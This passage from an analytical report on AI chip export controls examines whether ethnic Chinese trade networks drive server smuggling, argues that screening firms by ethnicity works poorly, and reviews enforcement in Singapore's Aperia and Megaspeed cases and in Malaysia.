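Rauch and Trindade estimated that ethnic Chinese networks increased trade in differentiated products by nearly 60% or more between countries with ethnic Chinese population shares as high as those in Southeast Asia. Differentiated products, such as clothes or machines, have no standard market price, and a buyer has to find the right supplier. The effect was smaller for standardised goods. They concluded that the networks help buyers and sellers find each other as well as discouraging cheating. In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Ethnic Chinese Networks in International Trade*, the smallest estimate for differentiated goods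 within Southeast Asia was over 150%, so the result was sensitive to the method.

*Ethnic Networks, Information, and International Trade* (Felbermayr, Jung and Toubal, 2009) reanalysed the data and found that the 60% estimate was probably two to four times too large. Its estimate is about 15%.

Most of the difference comes from how the studies account for each country's alternative trading partners. Two countries that are far from everyone else tend to trade a lot with each other, because neither has a convenient alternative. If both also have large Chinese populations, a simple gravity model overstates the network's effect by including trade that geography explains. Rauch and Trindade made a rough allowance for remoteness. Felbermayr and colleagues gave every country its own adjustment, which also captures factors such as a generally open trade policy. In the 1980 data for all goods, this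 change alone cut the estimated network effect by about four-fifths.

They also separated trade with China from trade between other countries where ethnic Chinese people live. The table shows how much the network increased total trade for an average pair of countries, using their preferred method.

| Year | Trade with China | Trade between two other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.7% | 0.07% |
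| 1990 | 8.2% | 0.05% |
| 2000 | 2.4% | 0.13% |

The 1980 and 1990 figures in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. The 2000 figures are based on a narrower measure, which counts people born in China but not their descendants abroad.

These averages include many pairs of countries with hardly any Chinese residents. Among the ten countries with the largest shares of Chinese residents, Felbermayr and colleagues found an effect on trade that did not involve China, about as large as that of a tariff cut of 0.65 to 1.05 percentage points. A network effect between Singapore and Malaysia is therefore plausible but modest.

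Migrant networks from other countries also affect trade. Felbermayr and colleagues compared networks in the 2000 data and found that the Moroccan network had the strongest effect, followed by the Ghanaian and Danish ones. The Chinese network was near the bottom of those with a measurable effect.

Trade with China is more relevant to smuggling, since the chips end up there. Felbermayr and colleagues suspected that much of the larger effect on that trade came from emigrants' taste for products from home, but this taste can explain only China's exports. Martinez-Zarzoso and Rudolf studied China's trade with up to 175 countries from 1973 to 2013 and found that the diaspora generally had a larger effect on China's imports than on its exports. The effect was among the strongest for imports of machinery and transport equipment, a category that includes computers in standard trade statistics. The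 diaspora also mattered more for trade with countries that had no regional trade agreement with China. This fits Landa's idea that personal ties substitute for formal arrangements where these are missing, as they are in illegal trade.

These studies are weak evidence about server smuggling because they cover lawful trade, most of it decades old, and measure populations rather than the owners of particular firms. A buyer of smuggled chips also needs less help finding the right product, since one H100 server is much like another, and mainly has to find a willing seller.

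### Evidence from tariff evasion

Tariff evaders are a closer parallel to chip smugglers because they also need partners who will break the law and keep quiet about it. In *Chinese Networks and Tariff Evasion*, Rotunno and Vézina (2011) compared what about 160 trading partners reported exporting to China in 2005 with what China reported importing, across around 5,000 types of product. If traders hide goods to avoid tariffs, reported imports should fall further below reported exports where the tariff is higher.

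They found that when a tariff was 10 percentage points higher, missing imports were about 32% higher. The effect was stronger for goods from countries with more Chinese-born residents. The paper reports an effect of nearly 40% for the United States, with 1.5 million such residents, and under 25% for France, with about 40,000. The coefficients in its table imply a smaller gap, with about 41% for the United States and 33% for France.

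The network effect was strongest for standardised goods, whose prices are easy for customs officers to check. For Chinese goods entering other countries, it was also strongest where corruption was high. The paper concludes that migrants help traders find officials who take bribes.

This result calls for caution because trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as shipping costs and goods that pass through a third country. The network effect also lost statistical significance in two of fourteen checks, both of which measured missing imports by value and accounted for how much each country traded with China. The paper suggests this may be because countries with many Chinese migrants also tend to trade a lot with China, and the effect held when missing imports were measured by quantity instead. The paper found no sign that Chinese networks increased tariff evasion on imports into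 Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines or Thailand, although Malaysia is one of the main suspected routes for chips.

Unlike tariff evasion, chip smuggling also mainly requires deceiving American suppliers and inspectors, so knowing which Chinese customs officer takes bribes is less useful. But chip smugglers may rely more on trusted partners than tariff evaders do, because an export ban leaves no lawful way to make the sale without a licence, whereas a tariff can always be paid.

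Two other studies show that such traders respond strongly to incentives. In *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei found that exporters sent a larger share of goods to China through Hong Kong when the Chinese tariff was higher, even though this route had no legal tax advantage. A study of ethnic Chinese clothing firms in Africa, which Rotunno and Vézina also worked on, found that some Chinese clothes seemed to reach the United States as African exports, perhaps 22% of Africa's clothing exports from 2001 to 2008. But this pattern appeared only for products under American quotas and only in countries whose trade terms made the detour worthwhile, although the business ties also existed for other products and in other places.

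### Price, secrecy and coincidence

Diversion has often happened without any overseas Chinese business network. In the Toshiba case, Japanese and Norwegian companies supplied the Soviet Union. India, one of the three transit countries in the chip shipments that C4ADS found, has a tiny ethnic Chinese population.

Company secrecy helps smugglers of any background. In *Singapore, explained*, Camba points to Singapore's protections for investors, nominee shareholders who hold shares for someone else, and parent companies in places such as the Cayman Islands. Together these can make it hard to find out quickly who is receiving the goods. C4ADS recommends that suppliers keep checking customers after a sale and that BIS coordinate with governments in the region. Both measures would work the same way whoever owned the companies.

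Chinese-owned firms would also appear in many smuggling cases even if ethnic ties played no role. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnic Chinese, and people of Chinese descent own many businesses elsewhere in Southeast Asia. If they owned 60% of the firms that trade in servers, and ethnicity had no effect on who smuggles, then on average six out of ten smuggling firms would be Chinese-owned. A sample of ten would include seven or more such firms about 38% of the time, so finding seven would be almost no evidence that ethnic ties matter.

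Because the customers are in China, someone in a smuggling chain probably has to speak Chinese, but the same is true of the lawful trade in palm oil or machine parts. To show that ethnic ties matter, a researcher would have to compare smugglers with honest firms in the same business, and nobody has a reliable list of either. Court records are a poor substitute because they often give a defendant's nationality but not their ethnicity, and guessing from surnames would add errors.

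Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If ethnic ties increased smuggling by 15%, Felbermayr and colleagues' estimate for lawful trade, about 574,000 would have arrived without them. If ties increased smuggling by 60%, about 412,000 would have arrived without them. Both rough figures are well within Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The theory suggests that ties could matter much more in illegal trade than in lawful trade, but the available studies can't establish how much more.

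Most likely, personal ties make some deals cheaper and safer, while chip prices in China and the weakness of checks determine whether smuggling is worthwhile. The African clothing study is the best support for this because it looked at places with and without the incentive. If so, breaking up one group of traders would raise smugglers' costs only until others took over its customers.

### Ethnicity as a screening test

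Even if ethnic ties made diversion easier, an owner's ethnicity could still be a poor guide to which firms to inspect, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 100,000 firms in a region could buy controlled chips, and 60,000 of them are Chinese-owned. Fifty firms divert chips, and 45 of those are Chinese-owned. A Chinese-owned firm is then six times as likely to divert chips as any other firm, which sounds like a strong reason to focus on Chinese-owned firms.

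But 45 diverters among 60,000 Chinese-owned firms is a rate of only 0.075%, compared with 0.05% for all firms. An inspector who suspected every Chinese-owned firm would be wrong about 59,955 of them, or more than 1,300 honest firms for every diverter, and would miss the five diverters that are not Chinese-owned.

Now suppose that BIS flags transactions instead, looking for new companies that have no record of buying advanced chips and can't show that their data centre has enough electricity for the order. Say this picks out 1,000 firms, including 40 of the 50 diverters.

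| Which firms are flagged | Number of firms | Diverters among them | Share that divert | Diverters found in 1,000 random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| Chinese-owned | 60,000 | 45 | 0.075% | 0.75 |
| Suspicious transaction | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 40 |

If BIS had enough staff for 1,000 inspections, it would expect to find fewer than one diverter by choosing Chinese-owned firms at random, and 40 by following up suspicious transactions. The transaction test does better because very few honest firms fail it. A real test might perform worse than this invented one, but it would still be better than selecting firms by ethnicity unless it were more than 50 times worse.

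Ethnicity might still help BIS choose among the 1,000 suspicious firms. If BIS could inspect only 100 of them, it would find four diverters on average by choosing at random. If ethnicity were as informative within this group as among all firms, choosing only Chinese-owned firms would raise that to about six.

That gain depends on the assumption that 45 of the 50 diverters are Chinese-owned, and enforcement records could easily make this look true when it was false. Suppose all firms were equally likely to divert chips, but inspectors carried out 90% of their checks on Chinese-owned firms. About 90% of the diverters they caught, or 45 out of 50, would then be Chinese-owned, and the inspectors would take this as proof that they had been checking the right firms.

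Smugglers who know that inspectors focus on Chinese owners could also adapt cheaply by paying someone of another background to appear on the company's papers. They could forge a letter about a data centre's electricity supply too, but an auditor can check the supply by visiting the building.

None of this is an argument against asking about corporate ownership, which sellers have to do to comply with the headquarters rule.

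### The China Initiative

The United States has recent experience of investigations that people came to believe were singling out an ethnic group. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to counter national security threats from China, according to Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). The initiative covered trade secret theft and other economic espionage, but prosecutors also brought cases against academics over research grants, often about whether they had disclosed links with China.

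Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued for the initiative in a letter to the department. Grassley (2022) wrote that about 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, that around 60% of trade secret cases had some connection to China, and that the FBI was opening a new Chinese espionage case every 12 hours. WorldECR (2022) quotes the 80% and 60% figures from the department's own justification for the initiative.

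These figures are a good reason to give Chinese state espionage a high priority, but they are much weaker evidence about people of Chinese descent. Even if there had been 1,000 such cases and every defendant had been Chinese American, the defendants would make up 0.02% of a population of about five million. The percentages also cover only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so they partly reflect where investigators were looking.

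The China Initiative had disappointing results in court. Skadden calls its record mixed, and Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022) links its end to failed cases. Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he would "never be the same Gang Chen again" after prosecutors dropped their charges against him in January 2022.

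The following month Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative after a three-month review. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, a speech at George Mason University, Olsen (2022) said that real security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China, or viewed people with ethnic or family ties to China differently. Academics had also told the department that the grant cases were creating a chilling atmosphere for scientists. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Ends Trump-Era China Initiative* (2022) reports that Olsen described the opposition from civil rights groups as well-founded.

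Grassley objected that Olsen was making the country less safe to satisfy a criticism Olsen knew was wrong. According to the letter, Olsen had conceded that all the accusations of racism were unfounded. That goes further than the speech, in which Olsen defended the department's motives but accepted that the initiative had damaged trust. Both men considered the Chinese government a leading threat, but they disagreed about whether the harm to trust justified dropping a programme aimed at one country.

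Olsen's evidence for that harm came from what scientists and civil rights groups had told the department. Their accounts show that the fear was real enough for officials to change course, but not how many researchers left the country or avoided certain work because of it.

The national security division then began supervising investigations of academics more closely. Olsen said it would consider the evidence of intent, whether a false statement had mattered, and whether there was a real connection to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission would be less likely to face charges. Prosecutors still brought espionage and export control cases involving China, including the chip smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026.

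Olsen also gave a practical reason for protecting trust, since losing it can alienate the communities whose help investigators need. The same applies to chip controls. The Toshiba sales came to light because a Japanese trader who had worked on the deal reported them. Today a Chinese-speaking server dealer in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur is more likely than an official in Washington to hear that a new company is paying far too much for H100s, but a dealer who expects to become a suspect has good reason not to report it.

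## Disputed question: will host governments enforce? Singapore

Singapore's main criminal case over AI servers began with an anonymous tip. In February 2025 the police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, using powers that American officials do not have there. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, mostly with fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors have not accused any of the defendants of breaking American export controls, which are not part of Singapore law.

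Singapore is a favourable test for the view that Washington should rely on other governments to enforce its chip controls. It has capable police, close ties with the United States and a reputation to protect. If enforcement fails there, it is unlikely to do better in countries without these advantages.

### Which rules Singapore enforces

Singapore's own export control law is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002. Its list of controlled goods follows four multilateral regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). A company can face criminal penalties if it exports listed goods without a permit, sends them through Singapore without one, or gives false information about them.

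The American chip rules are outside this system. Tan told parliament on 18 February 2025 that they were unilateral and that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce them. But Tan expected companies in Singapore to take such rules into account where they applied, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). Customs officers would help foreign investigators as far as Singapore law allowed.

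The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, defended this policy in the same debate. He argued that any of about 200 countries could write its own export controls, and that Singapore cannot be obliged to enforce them all. He added that a small trading state depends on common international rules and should say the same thing in Beijing and Washington. The argument looked stronger eight months later, when China announced its own controls on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. A government that enforced American rules simply because Washington asked would have had trouble explaining why it ignored China's.

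Singapore has been more flexible in the past. In the 1980s it negotiated a licensing arrangement with the United States linked to CoCom, which it had not joined. In April 2025 it also advised companies to check their customers and take legal advice on other countries' controls on advanced chips, as WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* describes. Companies face no penalty simply for ignoring that advice, but they can be penalized for lying to a supplier.

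### How an American rule leads to a Singaporean offence

American law makes suppliers responsible for what they know about their customers, so a company such as Dell asks buyers to say who will use the servers and to promise not to pass them to anyone else. A buyer in Singapore who answers dishonestly may be guilty of fraud by false representation under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

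Suppose a company in Singapore orders servers and tells the supplier that it will use them itself, although it has already agreed to sell them to another firm. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company made the statement, that it was false and that the company was dishonest. A sales contract and some emails could be enough, and the police can seize both in Singapore. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the servers contained controlled chips, that they reached China or that anyone broke an American rule.

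Singapore's fraud law, like others, can be used only against people who lie, and a buyer whose supplier asks no questions doesn't have to lie. Singapore's enforcement therefore depends partly on how carefully American companies question their customers.

### The Aperia case

The raids took place on 26 February 2025, when the police were investigating 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Two were the chief executive and the head of sales of Aperia, a Singapore technology group, and the third allegedly controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life.

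K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said that the tip had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request. In CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The servers probably contained Nvidia chips. Singapore did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, and it asked the Malaysian and American authorities for information.

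Shanmugam rejected speculation linking the case to evasion of the American controls. But the Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* reports that the case came to light after an American investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer suspected of getting Nvidia chips through countries such as Singapore. Both accounts could be true, since an anonymous informant may have been following the news.

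Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer in April 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) accuses the three Aperia executives of conspiring to tell Dell falsely that an Aperia company would be the end user.

In July, prosecutors charged companies in the case for the first time, naming three in the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) lists Dell, Super Micro and Asus as the suppliers that Aperia allegedly deceived between November 2023 and February 2025. The police also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they allege the chief executive bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

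The man behind Luxuriate Your Life allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. If he did, the story was well chosen, because American rules at the time generally allowed a Singapore company to buy chips and rent them out.

The latest charges, on 13 November 2026, are against Superphi and NJ Global Financial, two companies that bought from Aperia, and a man who held senior posts in both. The companies bought 917 servers in 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). The man faces one count for each purchase.

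Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts the total value of the 917 servers at more than US$100 million. If the total was close to $100 million, the average server cost about $109,000, well below the $281,000 for each H100 server in the American indictment of Greg Lui. Many of the servers may therefore have held fewer or weaker chips. Singapore officials say only that the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips.

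Prosecutors allege that Aperia obtained the servers by fraud, which made the servers the proceeds of a crime, and that Superphi and NJ Global had reasonable grounds to believe this. They do not accuse either of these two companies of lying to Dell or anyone else. If the courts accept the prosecutors' argument, a reseller further down the chain can be guilty even if no supplier ever asked it a question.

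For each charge, a company can be fined up to S$1 million or twice the value of the criminal proceeds, whichever is higher. If the court treated the servers' full value of about S$129 million as criminal proceeds, the maximum fine for all 41 purchases would be about S$258 million. Such a fine would matter much more to an established business than to a shell company with an empty bank account.

The allegations remain unproven. Aperia denies wrongdoing and says the group and its chief executive are cooperating with the authorities, according to The Edge Singapore. A lawyer for the man charged in November told the court he was also cooperating. That part of the case returns to court on 4 January 2027.

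### Megaspeed's growth and ownership

Megaspeed is a much bigger case, and Singapore has not charged the company. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, it was founded in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed and its affiliates reportedly imported $4.6 billion of hardware, about 45 times the value of the servers in the latest Aperia charges.

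Much of Megaspeed's business was in Malaysia. Its subsidiary there, Speedmatrix, had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Malaysia is conducting its own inquiry into Speedmatrix.

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent company was in China, the headquarters rule has applied to its purchases since November 2023, but the public evidence does not show whether it was. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* names Megaspeed's owner as Swiftdata, another Singapore company, which leaves open who owns Swiftdata. The ties to China that C4ADS suspects would not prove that the parent company was there, because a person can have such ties without running a company from China.

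Alibaba's connection is better documented. According to the *Financial Times*, its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent Megaspeed money through Speedmatrix in 2024, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as security. Megaspeed's internal records also list an Alibaba subsidiary as a customer. These ties do not make Alibaba Megaspeed's parent company, even if the lender could take over the borrower's assets after a default. The *Financial Times* also reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. If so, Nvidia presumably knew about the relationship and could have asked more questions.

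### Two investigations of one company

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore's police and customs service started their own investigation in February 2025, as part of the same wider inquiry into false statements about servers. They wanted to know whether servers that companies had sent to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations in Singapore.

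The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* reports that American agents and Singaporean officers jointly carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed on 24 June 2025. The Americans interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore's police questioned her the same day and impounded her passport.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. However, ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) cites American media reports that Megaspeed bought more than $800 million in chips for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. If those reports are right, Megaspeed probably found other sellers, so Nvidia's refusal alone did not cut it off.

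In February 2026 Singapore's police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the suspected false declarations. They returned her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that they gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning. It did not investigate American suspicions that she had links with Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

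Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, as well as six other people who have not been in the country since the inquiry began. Its police therefore have to pursue these six outside their own territory, as American agents do when they investigate a reseller in Singapore.

The American criminal investigation is also still open. On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex, on the Entity List. BIS is likely to refuse any licence to supply them. It can list a company without a conviction, so a listing does not prove a crime.

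Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to challenge the decision.

BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after the joint check. Ten days before the listing, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly complained that the Commerce Department had still not acted. BIS could have listed the company without Singapore's cooperation, so Singapore's conduct cannot fully explain the delay.

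Some experts also doubt that the listing will have much effect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that BIS did not give the seven companies "Footnote 4" status, an Entity List designation that extends the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made goods. He argues that the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's AI processors, since most of them are made in Taiwan.

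Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* responds that the advanced-computing version of the rule already covers the most powerful chips wherever they are made. The remote-access rule already required suppliers to get a licence to send such chips to Singapore or Malaysia, but BIS will now refuse by default. Tom's Hardware has the better argument about leading AI chips, but McGuire's objection is more serious for weaker foreign-made chips that fall below the advanced-computing rule's limits.

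### The help that did not arrive

Singapore says it learned only at the June 2025 check that the United States was interested in Megaspeed. The American investigation had begun the year before, and Singapore's own had been running for four months. If that is right, two friendly governments were investigating the same company without sharing information.

Singapore's police afterwards sought records from the United States and the destination countries, because declarations made in Singapore were not enough to establish where the servers had gone. They particularly wanted information about Super Micro, which gave only "limited cooperation", according to the home affairs ministry. Police and government lawyers raised this with American officials at a meeting on 7 July. The police then repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September 2025. In November 2026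 the ministry said it had still received little information or assistance about the company.

Super Micro disputes this, saying that it has engaged with all of Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that the authorities believed Super Micro was involved in the server transactions under investigation. Both statements could be true if Megaspeed bought Super Micro servers from a reseller. In that case, Super Micro might have had no sales records under Megaspeed's name, and Singapore would also have needed the reseller's records.

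American officials have not explained their side. The Justice Department referred questions to its March 2026 announcement of the Super Micro-related arrests, and the FBI did not reply, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. Teo declined to speculate but said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. American prosecutors may have been preparing the Super Micro-related indictment in 2025 and not wanted to alert suspects, which would explain some of the silence before March 2026 but not in the months after.

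Missing records also help explain why the Aperia case has moved faster than the Megaspeed case. The table compares what investigators must establish in each.

| Case | Suspected offence | What prosecutors must show | Where most of the evidence is likely to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia | Lying to suppliers about the end user | Aperia dishonestly claimed that one of its companies would be the end user | Singapore |
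| Superphi and NJ Global | Acquiring the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud | The fraud took place, and the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe it | Singapore |
| Megaspeed | False declarations about servers sent to Malaysia | The servers went somewhere other than declared, and the people responsible were dishonest | Malaysia, the United States and any later destination |

In the Aperia case, a record of resale to another Singapore company could be strong evidence that the group was not the end user, and it would matter little whether the servers ended up in Johor or Shenzhen. In the Megaspeed case, the servers' destination is central to the suspected offence.

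The finding of insufficient evidence against Huang is therefore weak support for either side. Singapore's police held her passport for eight months while asking other governments for records, so the finding does not show that Singapore was unwilling to act. Many of those records never came, so it also leaves open what happened to the servers. Singapore's explanation calls for some caution because the ministry gave it in November 2026, when the government was under pressure to explain why it had let Huang leave, and it is the only detailed public account of the requests.

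### Singapore's answer to the remote-access rule

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details of the remote-access rule and wanted "trusted access" to American chips for legitimate companies. Singapore did not denounce the rule or promise to enforce it.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was more concerned about chips used in Singapore than about those only billed through companies there. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention* (Tham, 2026) reports that he expected to manage any loss of transit trade and offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. On 17 November, Teo discussed the rule with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for access.

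Singapore has a commercial reason to cooperate. Its companies now need licences that American competitors in the same building may not need. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* reports that the telecoms group Singtel expected minimal impact on its AI cloud service, which has installed 4 of its planned 6 megawatts of capacity, but would work with the government to get the necessary licences. Because BIS considers a host government's cooperation when it decides on licences, helping American investigators could make it easier for companies like Singtel to buy chips.

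On 24 November, Wong said that Singapore still would not enforce American controls itself, but was working with Washington on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement", The Straits Times reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. This could give American officials regular access, instead of making them request it case by case, without Singapore changing its policy on unilateral controls. Neither government has published the details, so it is unclear whether the mechanism would include inspections or only shared information.

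The remote-access rule may also widen the use of Singapore's fraud law without new legislation. Suppliers now have to find out how data centres check their customers and whether Chinese companies use the chips. In 2024 they did not have to ask, so an operator in Singapore with a large Chinese customer might have had no reason to lie. If an operator now dishonestly hid such a customer from its supplier, it could commit the same kind of offence that prosecutors allege against Aperia.

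### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Most of the chips that companies buy through Singapore never go there. In the third quarter of 2024, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but goods physically delivered there accounted for less than 1%, according to Tan. Nvidia later put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of its revenue for all of fiscal year 2025, in a statement quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*.

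Jamus Lim, an opposition member of parliament, said in the February 2025 debate that Nvidia had earned $91 billion in the nine months to October 2024, around 20% of it from Singapore. That would be about $18 billion. If less than 1% of the total was for goods delivered in Singapore, as in the third quarter, those goods were worth under $1 billion.

Multinational companies often pay for equipment through a regional office and have it delivered to another country, so the other $17 billion is not an estimate of smuggling. Lim likewise attributed such figures to legitimate accounting. A bill sent to Singapore for servers in Taiwan or Malaysia is ordinary business unless someone has lied about the user or the destination.

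Singapore can inspect little of this trade in person. Its officials can visit a local data centre to check that the chips are there, but only a small share is delivered in the country. For chips that go elsewhere, Wong said Singapore had "no control, no visibility" over their use, as quoted in The Straits Times' *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*.

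That is true of the servers but not of the companies that buy them. A buyer with a Singapore billing address may also have directors, contracts and bank accounts there, and the police can use this evidence even if the servers went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

Singapore could also do more under its export control law. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers brokering as well as shipping, and brokering generally means arranging a sale of goods that move between other countries. If Singapore added advanced AI chips to its control list, it could probably require permits for many deals that local companies arrange abroad. Officials could then act against a buyer who made a forbidden sale, even if the buyer had been honest. But this would be a control that no multilateral regime has agreed to, and Singapore's ministers have so far offered Washington information and access instead.

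## Disputed question: will host governments enforce? Malaysia, Taiwan and others

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore in one respect, by requiring companies since July 2025 to get a permit before sending powerful American AI chips abroad. Taiwan plans a similar rule. Thailand has not fully implemented its export control law. The United Arab Emirates has made security commitments to Washington about the chips it buys.

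A formal alliance with the United States is a poor guide to how well a country controls chips. Thailand is a treaty ally, but its export controls are weaker than those of Singapore or Malaysia, which are American partners but not treaty allies. The Emirates are also partners without a treaty alliance, and Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, though it relies on American support against China.

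### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

The Malaysian permit, required under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, covers exports, re-exports, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Giving customs false information about such goods is a separate offence under the Customs Act 1967. A trader who openly ships an H100 server from Johor to Shenzhen without a permit therefore breaks Malaysian law, whereas prosecutors in Singapore have had to look for a false statement to bring charges.

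Importing the same server needs no permit, probably because Malaysia wants data centres, which need chips. Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister for investment, trade and industry, said on 12 November 2026 that restricted chips should be imported for domestic use, not re-export. He added, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate a company that buys chips for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

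This arrangement is weak because customs officers can't notice that a server has left if they never knew it had arrived. On 1 December, Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked Washington for a list of the companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

That admission is surprising. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* reports that the *New York Times* had already used trade records to count more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, between June 2024 and June 2025. Product codes that do not separate AI servers from laptops may partly explain the government's difficulty, but reporters still identified at least one very large importer.

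### The Speedmatrix inquiry

Malaysian ministers gave different accounts of Speedmatrix in November 2026. On 10 November Johari said the ministry had not opened an investigation because it had seen no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. On 13 November the ministry denied ever clearing Speedmatrix and said it was checking with customs whether any of the company's chips had left the country.

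The next day the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, disclosed that the police had been investigating chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports that Johari's ministry was leading the inquiry, which also involved customs, the central bank and the tax authority. Saifuddin would not say whether investigators had found evidence of diversion, and did not specify whether Speedmatrix was a suspect.

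The accounts are compatible if the police were investigating the general allegation rather than one company. But after 19 months the inquiry had produced no charges that Saifuddin could cite. The trade minister, Johari, still talked as if Malaysia were waiting for other governments to act first. "We cannot simply accuse," he said on 18 November, asking for the shipping manifests of any company alleged to have re-exported chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

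Singapore seems to have been waiting too. Its police say they asked destination countries for records, but Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The Singapore police may have asked informally. Either way, both governments were looking for evidence from abroad.

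Timing could also hinder a Malaysian prosecution. The 200 shipments arrived before the permit requirement began in July 2025. If any of those chips also left Malaysia before then, a prosecutor could not charge anyone for re-exporting them without the new permit, and would need evidence of a false customs declaration or a breach of an older provision of the Strategic Trade Act. The permit rule would apply to later re-exports, including those of any chips that Megaspeed reportedly kept buying for Malaysia until February 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

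### The planned disclosure duties

In November 2026 Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government intends to put this into law, and the digital ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the requirement will apply only to chips under American export controls. A data centre that used only Huawei processors would have no chips to report, so the purpose is evidently to satisfy the American rules rather than to give Malaysia a complete picture of its own AI industry.

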